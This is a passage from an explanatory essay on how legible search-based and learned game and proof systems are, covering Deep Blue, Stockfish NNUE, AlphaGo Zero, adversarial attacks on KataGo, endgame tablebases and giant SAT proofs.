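The match tested these limits on legibility in public. Kasparov won the first game. Near the end, Deep Blue was already losing when it made a rook move that lost at once. In the radio report *Kasparov vs. Deep Blue* (Foo, 2014), Campbell said the machine had been calculating a move that would prolong the game, then switched "at the last second" to a completely different one. He blamed a bug that made it play a random move.

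Hsu gives a matching account in his book *Behind Deep Blue*, which is quoted in the online discussion *Did a bug in Deep Blue lead to Kasparov's defeat?* The machine had intended 44...Rf5 but played 44...Rd1 because of a bug in how it managed its time. The same bug had already made a smaller version of Deep Blue throw away a pawn in a training match. Hoane fixed it on the night after game 1. By then, Hsu writes, it had "haunted us for over a month", so even engineers who could read the whole program had needed weeks to find the fault.

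People who saw only the move had a harder time understanding it. Campbell had heard that Kasparov's team stayed up that night looking for the logic behind it. Campbell suspects that Kasparov came to overestimate the machine and so missed a chance to draw the second game. Kasparov disagrees. After speaking to him, his aide Mig Greengard told Foo that the idea was ridiculous and that the move had not affected Kasparov's later play. Two of the designers attest to the bug, but its effect on Kasparov is a guess.

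Even an expert can easily make the mistake that Campbell attributes to Kasparov's team, which is to find a plausible reason for a random move. Hyatt, who wrote a strong chess program, at first rejected the story about the bug. According to another contributor, he had suggested that the rook move might have been the best one a very deep search could find. He changed his mind after he saw the passages from Hsu's book.

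### The logs of game 2

After losing the second game, Kasparov suggested that Deep Blue had cheated with help from a human player. On move 36, Deep Blue could attack Black's weak pawns by moving its queen to b6. The Independent reported that everyone expected this, because computers of the time tended to take material when they could. But taking the pawns would have given Kasparov counterplay. Deep Blue instead exchanged a pair of pawns and, a move later, placed its bishop on e4, which blocked the counterplay. The newspaper's chess column called it "a very human sort of decision". Kasparov resigned in a position that analysts later found he could have drawn.

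The designers place the glitch in game 1, and the surviving record of the bishop move in game 2 looks like that of an ordinary search. TIME later conflated the two episodes, suggesting that the move that prompted the accusation may have been the glitch.

Kasparov asked for that record during the match. According to the *Washington Post* of 12 May 1997, reproduced in *Deep Blue Defeats Kasparov in Game 2*, IBM agreed the day before the match ended to leave a copy of the logs with a neutral party. After winning, it said it would not release them to Kasparov or the public. Tan denied that the machine had received any human help and said parts of the logs might appear in scientific journals. IBM then dismantled Deep Blue and declined a rematch. According to Mader (2006), in *Game 2, IBM Kasparov vs. Deep Blue, move 36.axb5*, IBM put the logs on its website about three years after dismantling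 the machine.

Reader comments signed with Benjamin's name under Silver (2015), *Deep Blue's cheating move*, give a different account, in which Kasparov saw the logs immediately after the match. The two accounts are compatible if IBM showed him the printouts without letting him keep them, but neither includes that detail.

Hyatt reproduced the log for the bishop move. Deep Blue searched to one depth, then started again one ply deeper, and printed its current best move as it went. The scores are apparently in hundredths of a pawn and the times in seconds.

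| Depth | Preferred move | Score | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | Queen to b6 | 53 | 9 |
| 10 | Queen to b6 | 55 | 33 |
| 11 | Bishop to e4, after the queen move fell to 32 | 37 | 182 |
| 12 (unfinished) | Bishop to e4 | 37 | 199 |

Deep Blue rated the greedy-looking queen move highest until a deeper search found a problem with it. The bishop move then scored higher, apparently by a twentieth of a pawn. The log contains no sign that a grandmaster intervened, and a chess programmer would expect this sequence from alpha-beta search.

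But the log does not show what the problem was. After the switch to the bishop move, it gives the expected continuation for that move but no refutation of the queen move. Hyatt could offer a likely reason, one that a club player can understand, only because he ran his own program, Crafty, on the same position on a different machine. Crafty also chose the queen move at first and then switched to the bishop move. Its earlier line had Black retreating a bishop, as Deep Blue's had. A deeper search found that Black could exchange rooks and then queens, which left White with a smaller advantage.

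The previous move, the exchange of pawns, is harder to check in this way. Mader estimated that Deep Blue had searched about 55 billion positions before playing it. He had two commercial programs search at least that many, which took 21 hours for one and 47 for the other, and both still preferred the queen move. Nine years later, the leading programs also chose the exchange. Silver shows one of them, Komodo 8, choosing it after 686 million positions, about an eightieth of Mader's estimate for Deep Blue. He adds that the queen move would also have kept a strong advantage if White had followed it with the bishop move. The modern programs' results make it plausible that a machine could prefer the exchange, but they don't establish how Deep Blue came to play it in 1997.

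According to Benjamin, the logs show each move as the machine's principal variation just before it was played. He presumably meant game 2, since by Campbell's account the search had not been preparing the rook move in game 1. One sceptic replied that IBM could have added the lines before printing them, and that only a public demonstration would have settled the question. A demonstration would have helped, but it could not have been decisive. Finding the move again would have proved only that the machine was able to find it, and because a parallel search may not repeat itself, the machine could have failed to find it even if IBM had not cheated.

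The logs were not written for outsiders either. Benjamin told the other readers that none of them would understand the logs and that even the programmers would find much of the content of little use. Someone replied that IBM could have published the important parts with an explanation. In another forum, sje rejected the accusation of cheating but thought IBM should have written software that produced "decently designed log files" (*My observations on Kasparov vs Deep Blue rematch*).

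Search is inspectable in the sense that every step follows a known rule and another program can check it. To inspect Deep Blue's search, Kasparov also needed IBM to save the steps in a usable form and hand them over promptly. IBM could have done both much better without weakening Deep Blue's chess, so much of the opacity he faced came from the company's choices.

### Deep Blue on both distinctions

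Deep Blue doesn't fit into one cell of the earlier grid, because its parts differ in both respects.

| Part | Source of its knowledge | What a person could follow |
|---|---|---|
| Alpha-beta search | Search | The procedure, easily; the full trace only with a computer, if someone had saved it |
| Evaluation function | Mostly hand-coded | Many single features; seldom the reason for a total score |
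| Opening book | Grandmasters' choices, with statistics from past games as a backup | The chosen moves, and often the chess reasons for them |
| Endgame tables | Exhaustive search | The correct result, usually without a reason |

Deep Blue beat the world champion using a procedure that its builders could read. We can't infer from its success what happens when the evaluation function is learned, as it later was in the strongest chess and Go programs.

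## Stockfish, AlphaGo Zero and KataGo: readable search over a learned evaluation

Stockfish is a free chess program, written by volunteers, that plays better than any human even on old hardware. For years it had the same basic design as Deep Blue, an alpha-beta search with a handwritten evaluation function. In August 2020 its developers kept the search but introduced a small neural network to evaluate positions. Because only the evaluation changed, the switch is closer to a controlled experiment than anything in Deep Blue's history.

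### An evaluation made of named terms

Stockfish's old evaluation was a sum of terms whose names a chess player would recognise. A course page from the University of Vermont reproduces part of the code. For most terms, the program works out a number for White and the matching number for Black, then adds the difference to the total:

score = sum over all terms of (White's number − Black's number)

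The terms include material, pawn structure, mobility (roughly, how many squares the pieces can reach), threats, space and king safety. Suppose White is a pawn ahead, which counts for +100, but 30 points behind on mobility and 95 behind on king safety. The total is −25, so the program slightly prefers Black. Anyone who sees the three numbers can tell that White's exposed king and cramped pieces outweigh the extra pawn.

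In the forum thread *Stockfish removes classical evaluation*, a contributor lists thirteen of these terms and reports that grandmasters learned from comparing the old evaluation's output with the network's. Another contributor says they had never heard anyone call the old evaluation human-like, and thinks it always led to typical computer play. Both could be right, since a program can add up concepts that human players use and still not play like a human.

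People chose the terms, but a machine helped to choose the numbers. Joona Kiiski, in *Stockfish's tuning method*, a forum post from 2011, explained that it was hopeless to tune a table one value at a time, because each value had too little effect on the program's strength. The developers instead gave each table two knobs:

new value = old value + bias + old value × amplitude / 100

With a bias of 3 and an amplitude of 10, the values 10, 20 and 40 become 14, 25 and 47. Kiiski also wrote *SPSA Tuner for Stockfish Chess Engine*, a program that sets such numbers automatically. SPSA changes many numbers at once in random directions, compares the result with that of the opposite changes, and moves the numbers slightly towards whichever did better.

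So the old evaluation's weights were already partly learned, but its terms kept their meanings. The mobility term, for example, still measured mobility after a machine had changed its weight. The remaining human contribution was mainly the choice of what to count, which the network was about to replace.

### The network that replaced it

NNUE stands for "efficiently updatable neural network", with the initials in reverse. It came from shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. According to Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation*, the network computes a score from basic inputs, and the developers trained it on millions of positions evaluated by moderate-depth search. A typical move changes only a few inputs, so the program can update part of the calculation instead of redoing it all. This makes the network fast enough for an ordinary processor.

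Copeland reported in *Stockfish Absorbs NNUE, Claims 100 Elo Point Improvement* that the new version examined about 50 million positions a second, half the usual speed. It still beat the version with the hand-written evaluation. In 60,000 very fast games, it won 24,193, lost 8,543 and drew the rest, a gain of about 93 Elo points. In another 40,000 games, with twice the time and eight processor threads, it gained 89.

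For a while Stockfish used both evaluations. According to *Stockfish NNUE*, an archived wiki page, a patch later that August used the network only for positions with fairly balanced material and the hand-written code for the rest, which made the program faster and gained about 20 Elo points. Stockfish 12 came out in September with the network on by default. Doggers reports in *Stockfish 12 Released, 130 Elo Points Stronger* that Stockfish 12 gained 130 points over version 11, a total that includes other changes.

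By 2023 the hand-written evaluation took up about a quarter of the code and did very little. Stockfish's *Remove classical evaluation* reports that deleting it would weaken the engine by roughly 2 Elo points, based on three tests of 100,000 games each. The developers deleted it from the development version on 11 July, according to Soszynski's forum thread. The first official release without it was Stockfish 16.1, in February 2024. In that version, a second, smaller network replaced the old code in its last remaining use, which was quickly scoring positions that were nearly decided.

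The developers had kept the old code partly because they hoped it would suggest further inputs for the network, but by 2023 they had given up on that. Stockfish 18, released in 2026, does give its network extra inputs that describe threats, which had been one of the hand-written terms, so people still choose some of the network's inputs.

### Two changes in one patch

The gap between the two evaluations widened with time. *SF wiki exploration*, a post that quotes Stockfish's documentation, puts the old evaluation about 250 points behind. A forum discussion, *Comparison between SF 16 NNUE and SF 16 HCE* (2025), gives nearly 300 for version 16. Jörg Oster objects in that discussion that the developers had by then improved the search with the network in mind, and it is doubtful whether those improvements help the old evaluation. The August 2020 tests are therefore fairer to the old evaluation.

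Even those tests don't isolate the cause of the gain. When the developers switched to the network, they gave up the hand-coded choice of terms and the readable list of terms at once. In the notation of the earlier scoring model, *a* + *b* came to about 90 points, and any split between them fits the results. The network also had far more adjustable numbers than the old evaluation, which could explain much of the gain by itself. Some of the programmers' chess knowledge may also have reached the network through its training data, since the searches that scored the first training positions presumably used the old evaluation.

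Separating the two effects would require a third evaluation that learns which terms to use, as the network does, but in a form that a player can read. All three evaluations would then need the same search time. Kiiski's tuning did part of this, since it learned the weights and kept the terms' names.

NNUE made Stockfish's evaluation less legible but left its search as readable as before. One user in the forum thread complains that NNUE is a black box that offers pure strength and "sucks out style". The score did become clearer in one respect, because since version 15.1 an evaluation of +1 has stood for a fixed likelihood of winning rather than the value of one pawn.

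### How AlphaGo Zero chooses a move

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19 × 19 grid, trying to surround territory. A player captures a group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it. A good evaluation function for Go is very hard to write by hand. Programs that combined search with handcrafted features had reached strong amateur level before DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, in 2016.

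AlphaGo Zero, from the following year, learned without any human games. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser et al., 2017) describes a single neural network with two outputs. The policy gives each possible move a probability, and the value estimates who will win, from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win. Earlier versions used a separate network for each.

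The program uses the network inside a Monte Carlo tree search. Unlike minimax, this search looks mostly at promising moves and averages what it finds. For each move it keeps the network's prior probability *P*, the number of visits so far *N*, and the average value *Q*. One simulation goes like this:

1. Starting from the current position, follow the move with the highest *Q* + *U* at each step, where *U* = *c* × *P* × √(visits to all moves here) / (1 + *N*), and *c* is a constant.
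2. On reaching a position that is not yet in the tree, run the network on it once to get move probabilities and a value.
3. Go back up the path, adding one visit to each move along it and including the new value in each average.

After a set number of simulations, the program plays the move with the most visits.

The term *U* steers the search towards moves that have a high prior from the network but few visits. For example, in a position with two moves and *c* = 1, move A might have a prior of 0.7, eight visits and an average value of 0.1, while move B has a prior of 0.3, one visit and an average value of 0.4. The square root of the nine total visits is 3, so A scores 0.1 + 0.7 × 3/9, or about 0.33, and B scores 0.4 + 0.3 × 3/2, or 0.85. The next simulation goes to B. If B keeps returning good values, its visits will overtake A's and the program will play B, even though the network gave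 A the higher prior.

During training, the program plays itself, running the same search millions of times. After each batch of games, an optimiser adjusts the network so that its probabilities move closer to the search's visit counts and its value moves closer to the actual winner. The improved network then makes the search stronger. People supplied the rules, a scoring method, the grid layout and the fact that rotating or reflecting a Go board doesn't change what the position means. DeepMind (2017) started the program from random play, and it went on to win 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee Sedol.

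Silver and colleagues made two further comparisons that bear directly on Sutton's claim. First, they trained a network of the same design to predict the moves of human experts. It predicted those moves better than the self-taught network did, but the self-taught player was beating it within a day of training. Second, they matched AlphaGo Zero against AlphaGo Master, which had the same network design and learning algorithm but had started from human games and used handcrafted features. AlphaGo Zero won 89 games to 11. In both comparisons the loser was also a large neural network whose reasoning nobody could read, so opacity can't explain the result. These comparisons test where knowledge should come from much more cleanly than the Stockfish swap does, and they don't support reading Sutton's claim as an argument for opacity.

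### The program with and without its search

Silver and colleagues also tested the network without search, the readable part of the program. The network alone, always playing the move it gave the highest probability, reached 3,055 Elo. The full program, with the same network and five seconds of search per move, scored 5,185. By the Elo formula, a gap of 2,130 points means the network alone would win about one game in 210,000 against the full program.

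So a large part of AlphaGo Zero's strength depends on a procedure that anyone can read. The search also depends on the network, which it runs at every new position and whose outputs it averages, so the 2,130 points can't be credited to the search alone. When the researchers kept the search fixed and changed only the network's design, one improvement added over 600 points and another added around 600 more.

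AlphaGo Zero's trace was far shorter than Deep Blue's. During training, it made 1,600 simulations in about 0.4 seconds, so five seconds at that rate would allow about 20,000. A person reading one position per second could finish them in under six hours, while a Deep Blue search would take centuries. But each entry in AlphaGo Zero's trace rests on a number from a network with no features to look up, whereas Deep Blue's evaluation was a sum of features that people had defined.

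Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, argues that the search tree is naturally legible because the argument for a move is just a sequence of board positions. In his view, the network's contribution is closer to a feeling about how promising a position is, built up from an enormous number of games, and nobody can trace it back to particular ones. He concludes that AlphaGo could show us part of its reasoning, "but not the most important part".

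Kulveit is mainly interested in people, and he worries that experts who have to justify every judgement will invent justifications or judge worse. He likewise predicts that shifting computation from the network to the search tree would weaken the machine's play. He also imagines a modified AlphaGo that uses its search to find a few lines of play that agree with the network's evaluation. Those lines might well convince us, but we would understand the evaluation only superficially.

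The ratings support some of this. The network alone was almost as strong as the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the European champion in 2015 (3,055 against 3,144), whereas older tree-search programs with handcrafted features were still at amateur level. But removing the search lowers the rating by 2,130 points, so it is hard to call the search unimportant, and the two parts depend on each other too closely to be ranked by these figures. A better test of Kulveit's argument is a case in which the network's judgement is wrong, because then we can see whether the readable tree reveals the error.

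### The ring that KataGo could not see

KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, works much like AlphaGo Zero. Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained another program solely to beat it (*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, 2022). Their attacker played against a fixed copy of KataGo and used KataGo's network in its search to predict KataGo's replies, but had no access to the network's weights. Training the attacker took about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo.

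The attacker is a poor Go player that loses to amateurs, but it beats KataGo with one trick. It places a small group of stones that looks dead and lets KataGo surround the group with a chain that joins up into a ring. Then the attacker slowly surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo fails to defend, although a human of its usual strength would easily find the saving moves, and the attacker captures the whole ring. For most of the game KataGo estimates its chance of winning at above 99%, and the estimate often drops only one move before the capture.

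More search helps KataGo, but slowly. A visit here is one simulation of the tree search.

| KataGo's visits per move | Attacker's win rate | Games played |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

Wang and colleagues estimate that with 4,096 visits KataGo is already much stronger than the best humans. Ten million visits would take over an hour per move on a good home computer.

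With unlimited search, KataGo would never fall for the trick, because it would play every line to the end and see the ring captured. A real search stops much earlier, at positions where the ring is still on the board, and the network scores those as won. If 990 of 1,000 simulations stop at such positions and return +0.99, while 10 reach the capture and return −1, the average is still +0.97. A longer search would gradually shift its visits towards the capture, so the outcome depends on whether KataGo finds the danger before it has to move.

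More search sometimes corrects KataGo's mistakes. Wang and colleagues collected ten positions in which KataGo had made the losing move at 1,600 visits, and with 500,000 visits it found a winning move in eight. But those positions came from an attacker that had trained only against weak search. With further training, the attacker learned to set traps that took more moves to close. The researchers then gave KataGo a billion visits in each of five positions from games it had lost at a million visits per move, and it chose a losing move in all five.

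Someone who audited the search tree behind one of these moves would find that the moves in it were legal, the averages were correct, and the chosen move had the most visits. But the error is in the values at the ends of the lines, and Kulveit is right that the trace contains no reasons for those values.

A Go player could have seen from the positions themselves that the ring was in danger, but only in a game that contained one, and such rings are very rare in normal play. Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo for practice and analysis since 2019, but as far as the researchers know, nobody had exploited the weakness before a program trained to win discovered it.

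Once the attacker had found the trick, people could follow it without knowing anything about its network. One of the researchers, an expert player, studied the game records and won 14 of 15 games against the top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He also won after giving the bot nine free stones at the start, a handicap with which a human professional would almost never lose to anyone.

### Attempts to repair it

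An earlier attack was easier to stop. It tricked KataGo into passing too soon, which ended the game while KataGo was behind. The researchers completely blocked this known failure in a learned system with a piece of hand-coded, readable Go knowledge, a rule that forbids passing until a pass can no longer change the result. The attacker then lost all 1,000 test games. The rule weakened KataGo only slightly, since the version with it won 456 of 1,000 games against the version without it when neither used search. The researchers then found the ring attack by repeating the attacker's training against the repaired program.

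Nobody has an equally simple rule for rings, so KataGo's developer, David Wu, added hand-picked ring positions to the training games. The original attacker won less and less often, and eventually won none of 50 games against a version from May 2023 that used only 32 visits. After more training, the attacker won 47% of games against the same version at 4,096 visits, still by exploiting rings.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* and got past all of them. The first was Wu's continued training on ring positions, and a new attacker beat the May 2024 version in 56% of games at 65,536 visits. The second alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo against it. After nine rounds, the last attacker still won 42% of games at 65,536 visits, though it had used only about a quarter as much computation as the defender.

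The third defence tested Wu's suggestion that KataGo might have learned a local way of judging whether a group is safe that fails on large groups. KataGo's network is convolutional, so it builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods. Tseng and colleagues instead trained a Go program around a vision transformer, which can compare distant parts of the board directly. The program reached the level of top humans, but an attacker beat it in 78% of games at 65,536 visits. Self-play may be the cause, because a program that only plays copies of itself is unlikely to explore strategies that neither side rates highly.

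All three defences increased the compute needed for an attack, and Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any one fixed attack took little compute. They think that training on a large enough variety of attacks might remove the vulnerability. The defended networks had seen many examples but still hadn't learned a rule that covered new variations. To a human, the new rings looked only slightly different from the old ones and were no harder to handle, and an experienced player can easily explain the defence to a novice.

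A program's ability to beat every human in ordinary games was poor evidence that its judgement was sound, and reading its search did not make up for that. This does not show that a readable evaluation would have been safer and equally strong, since nobody has hand-written one near KataGo's level.

### Reading the networks themselves

Other researchers have studied what the networks have learned. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021), co-written by the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, examines AlphaZero, which applies AlphaGo Zero's method to chess. The paper uses probes, simple models trained to predict a human concept from the numbers inside a network. If a probe can predict from those numbers that a king is in danger, for example, the network contains that information in an accessible form.

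"Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero" probed the network for a broad range of chess concepts and mapped when in training and where in the network each one appeared. AlphaZero had acquired a good deal of human chess knowledge without ever seeing a human game. This is encouraging for legibility because an explanation in human terms can be faithful only if the network has something that corresponds to those terms. But a probe shows only that information is present, and further experiments are needed to show that the network uses it to choose moves.

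*Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), by Schut and colleagues, instead looks for concepts that AlphaZero has and people lack. The researchers extracted candidate concepts from its internal representations without deciding in advance what to look for. They kept a concept only if they could teach it to another AI program and a mathematical comparison of AlphaZero's games with human games indicated that it was new. Four top grandmasters then studied positions that illustrated the concepts, and the results suggest that people can understand and apply them.

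Four players are a small sample, and because they learned from examples, a grandmaster may be able to apply a concept well without being able to state it. Still, both studies made a finished network somewhat more legible without changing its weights, so its playing strength stayed the same.

Wang and colleagues tried something similar on KataGo's blind spot. They compared pairs of positions that differed by a stone or two. One position in each pair had a closed ring and the other had a ring with a gap, though the gap made almost no difference to the real state of the game. In the 26th layer of the network, two or three of the 256 channels (each a board-sized grid of internal numbers) changed strongly across the entire board. The same channels differed between the original network and one trained on ring positions. The error may begin in an earlier layer, but these channels are a plausible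 place to look for its mechanism. The researchers could find them because they already knew from the attack which positions to compare.

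## Endgame tables and giant proofs: search that can be checked but not grasped

KataGo lost to the ring because its search had to stop somewhere and rely on a network's estimate of the position. Some searches need no estimates. A chess endgame table gives the exact result of every position with a small number of pieces, and a SAT solver, a program for logical puzzles, can prove that a puzzle has no solution. These results contain no learned judgements or human rules of thumb, so they help show how legible search is by itself.

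### Building a table backwards from checkmate

Deep Blue had tables for endings with up to five pieces, counting the kings. To build the table for king and queen against king, a program lists every legal position (about 37,000 arrangements, ignoring mirror images), once with White to move and once with Black to move. Then it works backwards:

1. Give the number 0 to every position where Black is in checkmate.
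2. Find the unnumbered positions where White can move to a numbered one. Each gets a number one higher than the lowest that White can reach.
3. Find the unnumbered positions where Black can move, but only to numbered ones. Each gets a number one higher than the highest that Black can reach.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until they turn up nothing new. The positions left over are draws.

Suppose Black's king is on c8, White's king is on c6 and White's queen is on h7, with Black to move. Black has two legal moves. If the king goes to b8, the queen mates on b7, and if it goes to d8, the queen mates on d7. Both resulting positions have the number 1, so this one gets 2, meaning that mate is two half-moves away. When a capture or promotion changes the set of pieces, the program looks up the result in the table for the new set.

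This is minimax without an evaluation function. The procedure uses no chess knowledge beyond the rules, and its output is easy to audit. A second program can compare each position's number with those of positions one move away. The number for a won position has to fall by one with each half-move until checkmate, so a table that passes all these comparisons is correct as a whole.

Bojun Guo and Ronald de Man completed the seven-piece tables in August 2018. *7-piece Syzygy tablebases are complete*, revoof's announcement on the free chess site Lichess, reports that the tables cover 423,836,835,667,331 positions in 18.4 terabytes, about a third of a bit per position. Guo spent five months generating them on two machines, one with 384 processor threads.

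Each extra piece multiplies the number of positions by about a hundred, so a thousandfold increase in computation, which took twenty years in the earlier example, adds only one or two pieces. A chess game starts with 32. Lichess now has a partial eight-piece table, also generated backwards, that covers about 1.3% of the possible positions. More computation always produces more exact answers, but this kind of search has solved only a small part of chess, and the strongest programs gain very little from using the tables.

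### A forced mate in 549 moves

In 2012 a team at Moscow State University computed an earlier set of seven-piece tables, which record the number of moves to checkmate. The longest forced mate in them, described in *Chess endgame news* (Haworth, 2013), takes 549 moves. White starts with a queen and a pawn against a rook, a bishop and a knight, and on move 6 promotes the pawn to a knight instead of a queen. After another 503 moves White trades the knight for Black's rook. White wins Black's knight 30 moves later and gives mate ten moves after that.

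The first few moves lengthen the record slightly. ChessBase's *8 piece endgame tablebases first findings and interview* (2022) quotes Marc Bourzutschky, a physicist who computes such tables, calling such openings "artificial preambles". He prefers to count the moves until the pieces on the board change. The longest eight-piece win he had found took 584 moves, though many people had expected one of more than 1,000.

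The only reason the table gives for any of White's moves is the number of moves to mate. One move mates in 312, say, and the others take longer. Chess players normally explain a win by its stages, such as driving the enemy king to the edge of the board, but no such stages are visible in this one. White's king visits 52 of the 64 squares. According to Haworth, only 13% of White's moves were the sole winning move, so White usually had an alternative. A slower win that a person could follow may exist, but the table's builders asked for the fastest.

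Players have learned much from smaller tables. In 1851 two experts proposed a way for a lone knight to hold out against two bishops, but the tables proved that the bishops generally win, in up to 78 moves. The composer Troitsky had worked out much of the theory of two knights against a pawn by hand, and ChessBase says that the tables confirmed much of it. The grandmaster John Nunn wrote three books based on the tables. Nunn (2013) also checked a classic book on rook endings against the seven-piece tables to find what its expert authors had missed, and counter-intuitive ideas turned out to be relatively common.

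Players don't necessarily know the answers just because they are in a public table, though. Haworth lists six games from the 2013 World Cup that reached seven pieces and then ended with the wrong result. Players lost two drawn positions, drew three winning positions and lost another winning one.

### The Pythagorean triples problem

A Pythagorean triple is a set of three whole numbers with *a*² + *b*² = *c*², such as 3, 4 and 5. The mathematician Ronald Graham offered $100 to anyone who could settle whether the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on can be divided into two groups so that neither contains all three numbers of a triple. Separating odd numbers from even ones fails, because 6, 8 and 10 are all even. In *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer*, Heule, Kullmann and Marek (2016) proved that no division works. The numbers up to 7,824 can be divided,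 but this becomes impossible once 7,825 is included.

There are 2<sup>7825</sup> ways to divide 7,825 numbers into two groups, a figure with 2,356 digits, so no computer could try them all. Heule and colleagues translated the question into logic. Each number gets a variable that is true if the number goes into the first group and false if it goes into the second. For each triple, one condition requires at least one of its three variables to be true, and another requires at least one to be false. A SAT (satisfiability) solver looks for values that meet every condition or proves that there are none.

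The solver saves work by following forced consequences. *The Science of Brute Force*, a later article in which Heule and Kullmann defend such proofs, gives a smaller example. The task is to colour the numbers 1 to 9 red or blue so that no sum *a* + *b* = *c* of three different numbers is all one colour. Suppose 1 and 3 are both blue. Then 2 must be red (because 1 + 2 = 3) and so must 4 (1 + 3 = 4). That makes 6 blue (2 + 4 = 6), which makes 7 and 9 red (1 + 6 = 7 and 3 + 6 = 9). But 2 + 7 = 9, so having all three red breaks the rule. This rules out the 128 of the 512 possible colourings in which 1 and 3 are both blue. Six cases of this kind rule out all 512.

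The Pythagorean problem needed far more cases. The first program split it into a million subproblems, each of which assigned between 12 and 49 numbers to groups. It chose where to split by testing which choices would force the most consequences. It then split these subproblems into billions of smaller ones, which a second solver refuted. The work took about 35,000 processor-hours, or two days on 800 cores.

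Heule adjusted three constants in the splitting rule by hand, which cut the estimated running time from 300,000 hours to 35,000. The constants are hand-coded knowledge of a sort, but they affect only how quickly the program finds the proof, so a reader who distrusts them can still check the result.

### Checking 200 terabytes

The solver's proof took up almost 200 terabytes. Each line adds a new condition, and in the basic case a checker tests it by assuming that the condition is false and working out what must follow. If this leads to a contradiction, the new condition follows from the earlier ones. The last line is a condition that nothing can satisfy. Heule and colleagues checked the whole proof in about 16,000 processor-hours. They also published a 68-gigabyte file from which anyone can regenerate it.

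Cruz-Filipe, Marques-Silva and Schneider-Kamp, in *Efficient Certified Resolution Proof Checking* (2016), used a checker that they had proved correct with Coq, a program for verifying formal proofs. After regenerating the proof in a more detailed form of 389 terabytes, they confirmed in 12 minutes that the million subproblems covered every possibility. Confirming that none had a solution took 2,608 processor-days, about five times as long as regenerating the proof.

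They add one condition, that the question must be translated into logic correctly. People have to trust this step, but the program Heule and colleagues used for it is only 19 lines long, so a person can read it.

### A proof without an explanation

Heule and colleagues call proofs like theirs "a giant heap of random information" from a human point of view, but they found a short explanation for the final step. In every valid division of the numbers up to 7,824 into two groups, 5,180 and 5,865 are in the same group, and 625 and 7,800 are in the other. Both pairs form a triple with 7,825, so 7,825 can't go into either group. Anyone can check the squares on a calculator, but the explanation for why those four numbers must be grouped this way is the search itself.

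Many mathematicians dislike such proofs because they don't help anyone understand the problem and are hard to generalise. One example is the Erdős discrepancy problem, which concerns infinite sequences of +1 and −1. The conjecture was that for any such sequence and any limit *C*, there is a step size *d* for which the running total of the terms at positions *d*, 2*d*, 3*d* and so on eventually goes above *C* or below −*C*. A SAT solver settled the case *C* = 2 with a proof of about a gigabyte, but that proof doesn't settle *C* = 3. Terence Tao then proved the conjecture for every *C*. However, the solver also found that 1,161 terms is the exact length at which every sequence must exceed the limit of 2, and Tao's proof doesn't give that number.

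*The Science of Brute Force* accepts that the proofs are beyond human understanding but still defends them. Heule and Kullmann argue that a proof's size is no reason to doubt it, because checkers can confirm a huge proof as reliably as a small one. They also think there may be "alien" truths, short statements that have only enormous proofs. Mathematicians who refused to accept such proofs would leave random gaps in their knowledge. For instance, the numbers up to at least ten million can be split into three groups, instead of two, so that no group contains a triple. A proof that such a split eventually becomes impossible might be too large for anyone to compute.

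Their most optimistic claim is that people can study a giant proof and learn from its structure. They admit that hardly anyone has tried, beyond removing redundant steps. Checking a proof also reveals which of the original conditions it used, and in hardware problems this can show that large parts of a design don't matter. In problems like the Pythagorean one, the proof typically uses most of the conditions, so knowing which ones provides little insight.

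Nobody has shown that the Boolean Pythagorean triples theorem lacks a short proof, and Heule and colleagues leave that question open. So far, people can read the procedure and machines can check every step of the trace, but nobody has a graspable reason why the theorem is true. "Opaque" therefore fairly describes this kind of search at only one of the three levels, the reason why the result is true.

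### Proofs found by AI

SAT solvers follow rules that their programmers understand, but when a language model writes a proof, people can't tell why it produced that proof. Duede and Davey (2024), in *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity*, ask whether people can get mathematical knowledge from such a model.

The four-colour theorem says that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions differ. In 1977 Appel and Haken reduced it to 1,834 cases and had a computer check them, which took over a month. The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that the theorem now rested on an experiment, because anyone who accepted it had to assume that the computer was reliable. Tyler Burge disagreed, arguing that mathematicians also rely on their memory of having proved a lemma, and that this doesn't turn their proofs into experiments on their brains. He thought the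 computer was doing Appel and Haken's own reasoning for them, only faster.

Duede and Davey agree with Burge, but they don't think his defence extends to neural networks. They imagine a network that has never misjudged whether a graph is four-colourable and that approves all 1,834 cases in a minute. Its record would be good evidence, but nobody could say what reasoning it had carried out. But if the machine produces a formal proof and a transparent program checks it, they think people can know the theorem by reason alone, even if nobody can read the proof or understand the machine that wrote it.

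The fast Fourier transform, which breaks a signal of *n* samples into its frequencies, takes about *n* log *n* steps. On 24 November 2026, OpenAI proved that the minimum is about *n*√(log *n*) for circuits that only add numbers and multiply them by constants. For a million samples, leaving out constant factors, that is about 4.5 million steps instead of 20 million. Andreas Maier reports in *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims...* (December 2026) that Lean, a program that does the same job as Coq, has checked a proof of the result. Anyone who has read the exact statement and trusts Lean can accept the theorem without following the argument. But a theorem about every *n* can't be proved by checking cases one at a time, so the proof must contain a general argument, which people may be able to learn.

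### When a check is enough

For some purposes, a check gives people everything they wanted from legibility. Chip designers use SAT solvers to look for an input that makes a circuit break its specification. If a checked proof shows that no such input exists, a short explanation would not make the chip's buyer any safer. A check can even be better than an explanation, since people can invent a convincing reason afterward. Heule and Kullmann say that for hard questions about safety and security, knowledge matters more than understanding, if we can trust the answers. On this view, an overseer of a powerful AI system could skip reading its reasoning and instead require proofs that the designs and programs it produces meet their specifications.

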